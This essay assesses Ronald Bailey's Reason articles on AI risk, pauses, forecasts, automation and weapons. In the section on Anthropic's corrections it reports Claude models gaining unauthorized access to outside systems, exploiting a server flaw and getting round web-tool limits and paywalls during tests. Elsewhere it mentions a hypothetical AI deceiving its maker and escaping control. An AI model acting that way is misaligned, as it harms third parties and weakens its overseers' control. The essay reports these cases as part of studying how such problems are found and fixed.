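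The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason for doubt in their book *AI Snake Oil*. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes their view that estimates of the risk from human-level AI are not meaningful because there is no past data to calibrate them. This is a good objection to Yudkowsky's confidence, but it is also a problem for Bailey, because if no past data bears on AI, then neither do failed famine forecasts.

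### Poor foresight on both sides

Bailey's argument that people can't predict disaster applies to safety too, as his own evidence shows. The March article lists failed technological forecasts that include hopes as well as fears: colonies on the moon, nuclear power supplying most of the world's electricity, and 10 million driverless cars on the road. He also quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong so far, which would include predictions that it will turn out fine. Yet Bailey makes a forecast of his own, which may be correct, when he writes that powerful AI is "surely" more likely to be developed safely in American and European laboratories than under authoritarian governments.

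His best reply would be that trial and error doesn't require a forecast of safety. People try something, see what happens and adjust because they can't see ahead. Stopping also has consequences that nobody can foresee, and some of its harms are certain. Reason's *AI Regulators Are More Likely To Run Amok Than Is AI*, from May 2024, quotes the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that making new things more expensive to try leaves existing hazards in place, where they go on doing harm. For AI, the article mentions slower progress on medicines, autonomous driving and safer materials.

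This reply is a strong one. About 60 million people die each year, or 30 million in six months. Suppose advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, and a six-month pause would delay that benefit by the full six months. By this rough estimate, the pause would lead to 3 million more deaths. With 8 billion people alive, it would save as many lives on average if it lowered the chance of extinction by 0.04 percentage points, or about 1 in 2,700. A pause that did nothing for safety would therefore be very harmful, but even a slight reduction in extinction risk beyond that threshold would justify it.

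Economists have studied the same trade-off in general form. *The Lurking Dangers in State-Level AI Regulation*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, traces the case for precaution to a 1974 paper co-written by the economist Anthony Fisher. If a decision can't be undone, waiting has value because it leaves more choices open later. In 1994, the economists Dixit and Pindyck added that waiting also gives up whatever returns the decision would have brought. Which consideration matters more depends on the size and permanence of the possible loss, and extinction is the extreme in both respects.

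So the dispute is about whether a pause would reduce the danger at all. Bailey doubted it would, chiefly because of China. The Future of Life Institute answered that six months is too short for other countries to catch up, which is plausible but doesn't help defend Yudkowsky's indefinite pause. A stronger argument against pausing came from inside the AI risk debate. *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* argues that a global pause is unlikely to achieve its aims, and that even a successful one would do more harm than good, because the powers needed to enforce it would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny. The choice is then between the risks of two irreversible disasters, whereas Bailey weighed delayed benefits against a danger he had mostly set aside. It is surprising that he did not make this argument, since he had distrusted a government monopoly on AI as early as 2007.

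### Trial and error when there is only one trial

The strongest part of Bailey's case is the passage he quotes from Altman. OpenAI planned to keep learning by releasing less powerful versions of its technology in order to "minimize 'one shot to get it right' scenarios". If each system is only a little more capable than the last, developers can find a fault while it is still small and fix it before building the next system.

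But Altman wrote "minimize", while Bailey describes OpenAI as choosing to learn from trial and error "rather than relying on" one shot. A developer can't choose to have more than one, because whether there is a second chance depends on what a superintelligence would do after its makers got something wrong. Yudkowsky writes in his essay that if people fail on the first try, "you do not get to learn from your mistakes ..." Bailey quotes three other passages from the essay but does not mention this one.

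Altman's statement also offers less support than Bailey suggests. The pause letter quotes another part of it, where OpenAI said it might at some point be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced developers to agree to limit the growth of computing power. The signatories replied that this point had come. OpenAI and the signatories therefore agreed that trial and error might need limits, but disagreed about when.

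Bailey had accepted the one-chance argument nine years earlier, in his review of Bostrom. The letter's first footnote even cites Bostrom's book as evidence that AI poses profound risks. His positions in the two years compare as follows:

| | 2014 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Could people correct a superintelligence? | Most likely not | He does not say |
| How seriously should people take the warnings? | Bostrom makes a strong case | With a grain of salt, though some signatories are serious people |
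| Should research slow down? | He reports Bostrom's preference for slow progress and does not object | No |
| Would rivals agree on limits? | Unlikely | Unlikely, at least in China's case |

The last row shows that Bailey kept some of his earlier views but changed how much weight he gave to the danger. The later article also fits uncomfortably well with a worry of Bostrom's that Bailey had reported in his 2014 review for Reason: people might ignore the existential risk and favor fast development because they hoped to share in the benefits.

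Someone could hold both positions. Bailey writes that GPT-4 was not a superintelligence, so developers could keep experimenting with systems like it and stop before they reached one they could not correct. But he would need to say how they would know when to stop, and he doesn't, even though he writes of humanity approaching "the moment when software can truly think". Or he may have come to doubt that AI would improve as suddenly as Bostrom feared. Hanson, whom he quotes with approval, thinks a sudden leap very unlikely, and if progress is gradual, developers will have many trials before the dangerous one. Neither 2023 article mentions the 2014 review, and Bailey does not seem to have explained the change anywhere.

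### Hanson's case for waiting

The Hanson quotation comes from a debate in Reason's May 2023 issue on whether to regulate AI, in which Hanson took the negative. Bailey quotes only his conclusion. Hanson gave four reasons for it:

- AI is mathematics and software, which governments mostly regulate only when it controls something dangerous, such as a plane or a bank.
- Developers test new software and monitor it in use more closely than most other products.
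- Software that goes wrong mainly hurts the firm that sells it and the firm's customers, whereas regulation works best at protecting third parties.
- Rules against failure work best when their authors have a clear idea of the typical failure, and nobody has one for future AI.

Hanson treated the intelligence explosion as the main opposing argument. It requires an AI that has its own goals, suddenly becomes vastly more powerful, and ends up with radically different values. He granted that this was possible but found it too extreme to worry about much. He compared a less extreme case, in which an AI deceives its maker and escapes its control, to a military coup, which is bad for one nation but not especially bad for others.

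His fourth reason is the best. It works well against detailed rules but less well against much of what the pause letter proposed, such as tracking large computing clusters, outside audits and liability for harm, because none of these requires anyone to know in advance how an AI will fail. Hanson also remarks that regulation usually proceeds by trial and error. If so, a government that starts early with light rules gets more trials. The coup comparison depends on many AIs having roughly equal strength, so that the others can contain one that rebels. Believers in an intelligence explosion deny that AIs would be so evenly matched.

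Hanson thought human-level AI was probably many decades away, so waiting seemed to do little harm. But he expected AI to have large effects. In *AI Risk Again*, also from March 2023, he predicted that sometime in the next few centuries the world economy would go through a transition lasting about a decade, after which it might double every few months instead of every fifteen years. An economy changing that fast would leave regulators little time to learn from their errors.

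Bailey had argued the affirmative side of the same debate. In *Debate*, he wanted to ban government agents from using AI for real-time facial recognition, since Americans might otherwise drift into "turnkey totalitarianism". He endorsed a United Nations call for moratoriums on such technology until governments could ensure that its use "cannot violate human rights". That standard puts the burden of proof on the user and demands near certainty, and he rejected it for AI laboratories two months later. *Moratorium*, Reason's page of articles on the subject, lists a 2021 piece in which he had already welcomed a facial recognition moratorium as "not a moment too soon", and a 2015 piece in which he called a moratorium on human gene editing pointless.

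Bailey distinguishes between governments and everyone else, which is consistent for a libertarian, since police forces, unlike laboratories, can compel people. But his warning that Americans could drift into totalitarianism without a ban is also a forecast of disaster, and he tells readers to distrust such forecasts about AI laboratories. He had better evidence for his own forecast, since Chinese police had already used surveillance data to find and question protesters.

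### What Anthropic's corrections caught

Three years later, the AI company Anthropic published unusually detailed accounts of its own errors, which show how trial and error works at a leading laboratory. The first, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), covers the more serious cases. On four occasions, Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. The testers had told Claude that it was in an offline simulation, but a setup mistake had left it connected to the internet.

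Anthropic found three of the four incidents by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on July 30. That search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering material to share with METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and found the fourth incident, from January, in the missed set. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found nothing else as serious.

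In October, Anthropic reported a milder group of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, notified the agencies and briefed the White House. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*.

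Much of this supports Bailey. Few people in 2023 would have written a rule about link shorteners, and the company discovered the problem by running the system, then fixed it without much trouble for anyone. It supports Hanson's second and third reasons less well, because the problem arose during the testing he relied on and affected people who were not Anthropic customers.

The correction was also slow and partly lucky. One intrusion went unnoticed for about seven months. The first search for such incidents missed it, and it was found only because Anthropic was preparing to share records with outsiders. The pause letter had asked for independent oversight, among other things. Anthropic also handled the milder cases with a small pause, stopping an activity until it understood the activity better. A seven-month delay does little harm when people can still retrain or switch off the intruding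 model, but if the intruder were a superintelligence of the kind Bailey described in 2014, the search would have started too late.

### After 2023

Bailey seems to have written little about AI risk since. The May 2024 article that quotes Wildavsky is probably his, because it reuses his old line that the precautionary principle means never doing anything for the first time. It mainly criticizes a Hawaii bill that would have written the principle into law and required developers to prove their systems safe. The objection fits better here than it did in 2023, since the bill's drafters wanted regulation even where the evidence of risk was "speculative". The article also criticizes a California bill on advanced models and quotes the researcher Jeremy Howard, who compared an AI model to a word processor whose maker can't prevent its misuse.

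Instead of either bill, Reason recommends Thierer's approach, which treats an algorithm as innocent until there is actual evidence of harm and relies on product liability and other existing law. That is sensible for a faulty medical chatbot, whose victims can sue, but after an extinction no one would be left to act on the evidence. The Internet Governance Project's *A review of the draft report of the California Working Group* (2025) argues more carefully that governments must respond to problems as they arise, but allows for anticipatory action over three or four years at most. On that view, the case for acting early depends on how soon the danger might come, a question that Bailey's general distrust of foresight excludes.

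In January 2025 he wrote about AI again, this time about competition, in Reason's *Is This New Chinese AI a 'Sputnik Moment'?*, which covered the cheap model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had released. He noted that American export controls had forced DeepSeek's developers to use much weaker chips, which gives some support to his earlier doubt that Western limits would hold back China.

Bailey was still writing for Reason in January 2026, when he covered cellphones and cancer, but he does not appear to have published anything on AI risk that year. In the same magazine, his colleague Robby Soave wrote *AI doom is misguided, not a psyop* (2026), Matthew Petti wrote *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026), and Neil Chilson reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for a halt. These articles are not evidence of Bailey's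 own views.

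## AI capabilities, jobs and forecasts in his reporting

Bailey told readers in 2023 to distrust forecasts, but his own reports on AI contain many. Most came from people he had heard speak, and several are now old enough to check.

### When AI would arrive

At the 2007 summit, Bailey heard Peter Voss, the founder of Adaptive A.I., say he was almost certain that AIs would arrive within a decade and thought it quite likely that they would take under five years. Kurzweil, who also spoke, expected them before 2030 and thought that within 15 years a $1,000 laptop would have enough computing power to simulate a human brain. In 2009, Bailey reported for Reason that Anders Sandberg, of the Future of Humanity Institute, thought the emulation of a human brain was only 20 years away. Bailey did not endorse any of these dates.

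| Forecaster | Forecast | Due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voss | AI, "quite likely" | 2012 | Wrong |
| Voss | AI, "almost certainly" | 2017 | Wrong |
| Kurzweil | Brain-scale computing on a $1,000 laptop | 2022 | Probably wrong |
| Kurzweil | AI | Before 2030 | Open, looks good |
| Sandberg | Emulation of a human brain | 2029 | Open, looks unlikely |

Voss was plainly wrong. The summit's speakers meant machines with general intelligence, but the best programs of 2017 each did one job, such as playing Go. Kurzweil's laptop prediction is harder to judge because nobody knows how much computing a brain does. In his book *The Singularity Is Near*, he estimated the figure at about 10 quadrillion calculations per second. In 2022, a $1,000 laptop with a good graphics chip could do roughly 10 trillion, about a thousandth of what his estimate requires.

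Kurzweil's date for AI has held up much better. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, whose authors all think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. These dates deserve some caution, because until this update even the author who expected such an AI researcher soonest gave only even odds of one before 2029, and the main evidence for the change is an estimate of how much AI is speeding up research at one laboratory. But Kurzweil could still be right if the group is two years too optimistic.

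Sandberg had forecast that people would end up uploading themselves unless artificial intelligence got there first, which it is now doing. In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 nerve cells. A human brain has about 86 billion, some 600,000 times as many. Sandberg also said that nobody knew whether a faithful copy would have a mind.

The 2007 speakers were less accurate about how AI would be developed. Bailey gathered that many of them wanted to raise an AI like a child. Sam Adams of IBM had led a project to build a machine with the abilities of a three-year-old, and Ben Goertzel planned to release virtual babies and pets into the online world Second Life for users to teach. Today's leading systems instead began by learning from huge amounts of text.

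Voss better anticipated what AI would be used for when he asked the audience to imagine AIs equal to 100,000 PhD scientists working around the clock on aging. In September 2026, Live Science reported in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. That is 880,000 agent-hours, or about 440 years of work for a person working 2,000 hours a year. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit for the method.

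### The survey in the 2014 review

In his review of Bostrom's book for Reason, Bailey wrote that about 10 percent of AI researchers expected a machine with human-level intelligence within ten years, 50 percent by the middle of the century and nearly all by its end. The numbers seem to come from a survey by Vincent Müller and Bostrom, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2014). Müller and Bostrom asked researchers to name the years by which they would be 10, 50 and 90 percent confident that a machine could do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

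The typical researcher gave a 10 percent chance of such a machine by 2022, which doesn't mean that 10 percent of researchers expected one by then. If all of 100 researchers gave it a 10 percent chance, none would expect it, because each would think it unlikely. If ten were certain of it and the other ninety ruled it out, 10 percent would expect it, but the typical researcher would give it no chance.

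In *[Link] Will Superintelligent Machines Destroy Humanity?*, readers of LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, argued about Bailey's sentence. One called it a misreading of the survey. Another found from a graph in the paper that about one expert in ten had given even odds of human-level AI by around 2020, and one in ten had been 90 percent sure it would arrive by around 2030. So perhaps one in ten thought it was 70 percent likely by 2025, which is close to what Bailey wrote. This reader suspected that Bailey had reached the right number by accident, and the first reader conceded this was possible.

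The mix-up was most likely accidental, since Bailey's 10 percent, 50 percent and "nearly all" match the survey's three levels of confidence. His middle figure is still correct, because if the median researcher gives even odds of human-level AI by 2040, then half of all researchers think it at least as likely as not by that date. The 10 percent and "nearly all" figures don't convert in this way. Bailey immediately added that superintelligence could follow in "days, hours, or even seconds", whereas the surveyed researchers expected it within about 30 years of the first human-level machine.

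No machine could do most human jobs by 2022, or by 2024, when Bailey's ten years ended. Anyone who expected such a machine by then was wrong, but a researcher who gave it a 10 percent chance was not, because that researcher thought it would probably not happen.

### Reasoning only when prompted

In 2023, Bailey found GPT-4 amazing and confounding. He quoted Microsoft researchers who saw "sparks of artificial general intelligence" in it but thought that much remained to be done. He added that the model could reason about a topic only when an outside prompt directed it to.

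That was a fair description of a chatbot but a weak reason to think the technology was far from acting independently. A short program can feed each of a model's answers back to it as the next prompt, along with the results of its latest actions, so that one instruction from a person sets off hundreds of steps. AI agents now work this way and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. OpenAI sells personal agents called Dots that can browse the web, send email and make purchases on their own initiative through accounts the user connects, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026). A person still has to set these agents up, so the limitation Bailey described still exists, but it restrains them very little.

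Bailey reported a better forecast in his January 2025 Reason article on DeepSeek. An unnamed AI insider told him that chatbots were like running one experiment at a time, while the American projects then under way would be like running millions at once to find new results in biology, physics and chemistry. Ten thousand agents working on one mathematics problem are far fewer than millions, but the insider was right about the direction. Bailey ended by asking whether DeepSeek was a Sputnik, a real challenge to American dominance, or a Buran, the Soviet copy of the space shuttle. He expected to know well before 2030. He also disclosed small holdings in Microsoft and Nvidia, both of which had lost value that morning.

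### Will robots take the jobs?

Bailey addressed the fear that robots will take people's jobs in *Are Robots Going to Steal Our Jobs?* (Reason, 2017). The opening presents the views of technologists such as Vivek Wadhwa, who predicted a "jobless future", and Bill Gates, who proposed taxing robots to support people who lost their jobs. It also includes a much-cited estimate from a 2013 Oxford study that 47 percent of American jobs were at risk of automation within two decades.

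Bailey sided with the economists. He began with past false alarms, as he does when writing about famines. John Maynard Keynes warned of "technological unemployment" in 1930, and *Time* warned in 1961 that new industries had few jobs for the unskilled. In 1989 the International Metalworkers Federation forecast that within 30 years as little as 2 percent of the world's labor force could produce everything people needed. Bailey noted in 2017 that this forecast had two years left to come true, and it had not come true by 2019.

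The economists' reply also explains why the alarms were false. A business that automates can cut its prices, so it sells more and may need more workers. Its customers spend the money they save on other things, which creates jobs in other industries, and new products create new markets. Bailey's best example is the cash machine. The United States went from 100,000 cash machines in 1990 to 425,000, yet the number of bank tellers also rose, from about 400,000 to 500,000. The economist James Bessen found that cash machines had made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches.

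The bank teller example is less convincing now, and it shows that one technology can add jobs to an occupation before another eliminates them. The number of tellers had grown by 25 percent, slightly less than the population, but it has since fallen below 400,000 as customers moved to banking by phone.

Bailey also discussed a finding by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo that each additional industrial robot eliminated 5.6 American jobs. According to Ricochet's *A Techno-Optimist Take on Automation and Jobs*, he answered that even the high estimate was only 670,000 jobs lost since 1990, whereas employers had hired 62.5 million people in the previous year. This compares a net loss over a quarter of a century with one year's gross hiring. A fairer comparison uses that year's net gain of 2.4 million jobs (62.5 million people hired, less 60.1 million who quit or lost their jobs).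 The high estimate averages about 25,000 jobs lost a year, roughly 1 percent of that gain.

Bailey was right that the total was small, but that was because there were few robots. Each one had a large effect. At 5.6 jobs lost per robot, a loss of 670,000 jobs works out to only about 120,000 robots. Software spreads faster than factory machinery because a company can run another copy as soon as it has the computing power.

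A commenter on Ricochet found the weak point in the economists' reply. If machines can also do the extra work that lower prices create, higher demand brings more automation instead of more jobs. The reply was right for two centuries because people could always do something that machines could not. Employment figures from the age of the cash machine can't show whether it will stay right, because that depends on how general AI becomes.

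Bailey bases his conclusion on a story from the economist David Autor. A time traveler tells Thomas Edison, Henry Ford and John D. Rockefeller that farming, mining, construction and manufacturing, which employed about 70 percent of American workers in 1900, will employ only 14 percent in 2017. She asks what the other 56 percent will do, and they have no idea. Bailey infers that people today can't name the jobs of 2100 either, and that this is no reason to think there won't be any. He is right, but this is also no reason to think there will be enough jobs or that they will pay well. He supports his optimism partly with another forecast, that cloud computing would create 8 million new jobs between 2015 and 2025.

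The evidence from 2026 is inconclusive. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) cites Census Bureau survey figures showing that a quarter of American businesses use AI, as do more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) reports that 16 percent of employees use AI daily. These figures measure AI use, not job losses. The Oxford estimate extends to about 2033, and it concerned the jobs that machines could do, not the number of people who would be out of work.

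Students seem less confident than Bailey was. Business Standard reported in *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (October 2026) that undergraduate enrollment in computer and information science fell by more than 12 percent in the fall of 2026. Students may be reacting to headlines as much as to job vacancies. Still, such students would have filled the 1.66 million "app economy" jobs that were Bailey's leading example of jobs nobody had foreseen.

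### Weapons and government by algorithm

In *Let Slip the Robots of War*, published in Reason in early 2015, Bailey argued against the ban on autonomous weapons that Wallach wanted. Supporters of a ban held that machines should not decide who dies, could not follow the laws of war, could not be held accountable for their crimes, and would make war easier to start. Bailey replied by citing the law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, who thought a robot's behavior mattered more than whether it had a conscience. The roboticist Ronald Arkin added that a machine without fear or rage might commit fewer atrocities than soldiers.

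Bailey's case against a ban on armed robots depends on robots being able to tell fighters from civilians at least as well as soldiers can. Anderson and Waxman admitted that robots were very far from that ability, though they saw no fundamental barrier to it. Bailey was therefore relying on a forecast of technical progress when he warned that a ban could be "a tragic moral failure". He also trusted that slow, incremental development would give people time to understand the weapons, which is his usual argument for trial and error.

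Bailey was much more suspicious of AI used by police and bureaucrats. He discussed the legitimacy of government decisions by algorithm in *Welcoming Our New Algorithmic Overlords?* (2016) and returned to it at length in *Can Algorithms Run Things Better Than Humans?* (2019). Police in Orlando, Florida, were testing Amazon's facial recognition software at a tenth of a cent per image. In a test by the American Civil Liberties Union, the same software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to criminal mugshots.

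His most telling case came from Los Angeles, where police gave people points based on rap sheets, license plate readers and earlier police interviews, then used trivial offenses such as jaywalking as a pretext to stop high scorers. Each stop added to the person's score, which justified the next one. The system lacked the error correction that trial and error depends on, because the stops it prompted counted as evidence that its scores were right.

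In the same article, Bailey himself passed on a warning about AI that went too far. He described a Chinese plan to reduce each citizen's trustworthiness to a three-digit score, and said it was due to cover all 1.4 billion people by 2020. By then, China had a patchwork of local trials, blacklists and company records, which could still be oppressive, but no single national score.

### Which way the errors run

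Several of these forecasters expected too much too soon. Bailey's March 2023 list of failed technological predictions leaves a similar impression because it includes only things that did not arrive, so it can't show how often technology arrives earlier than predicted.

He had reported an example of the opposite error in 2007. Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research, told the summit about a 1986 Arthur C. Clarke novel set 1,500 years in the future. In the novel, a library holds a few billion pages and answers one reader at a time in tens of seconds. Twenty years later, Google stored tens of billions of pages and answered tens of thousands of people in tenths of a second. Norvig drew no grand conclusion from this, and pointed out that world economic growth and life expectancy were not accelerating.

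Fortune (2026) reported on a study in which OpenAI's o1-preview, working from raw electronic health records, diagnosed patients better than doctors did. Adam Rodman, a doctor and one of the senior researchers, had thought the experiment would be fun but "wouldn't work that well." The researchers did not think AI was ready to replace physicians. But o1-preview dated from 2024, so it was already well behind the best systems when the result came out.

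A tournament in which people wrote down probabilities in advance is a fairer test than single cases, which can't establish a pattern and can be picked to suit an argument. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together experts on particular dangers and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the experts' median estimate of the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 was 6 percent and the superforecasters' was 1 percent, and the two groups differed most over AI.

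Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. When the institute later checked the forecasts, it found that superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it an 8.6 percent chance. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Hanson's long timeline for human-level AI now looks like a similar underestimate of AI progress.

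Forecasts have erred in both directions. Enthusiasts in the 2000s expected general AI too early, while careful forecasters in the 2020s underestimated how soon AI would do well on hard tests. Forecasts of AI's use in the wider world, such as roads full of driverless cars, have more often been premature, perhaps because a machine can pass a test long before companies, customers and regulators are ready for it. If so, slow effects on employment are poor evidence that the technology itself is advancing slowly.

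None of this shows whose extinction estimate was right. A reader commenting below the announcement quoted the superforecasters' figure for AI as 0.38 percent, about five times their figure for nuclear war. The estimates are also fragile. In a separate survey, members of the public gave answers about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. About 42 percent of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a community that is very worried about AI. The participants most and least worried about AI mostly agreed on 45 shorter-range questions, so the answers can't do much to show which group is right about extinction.
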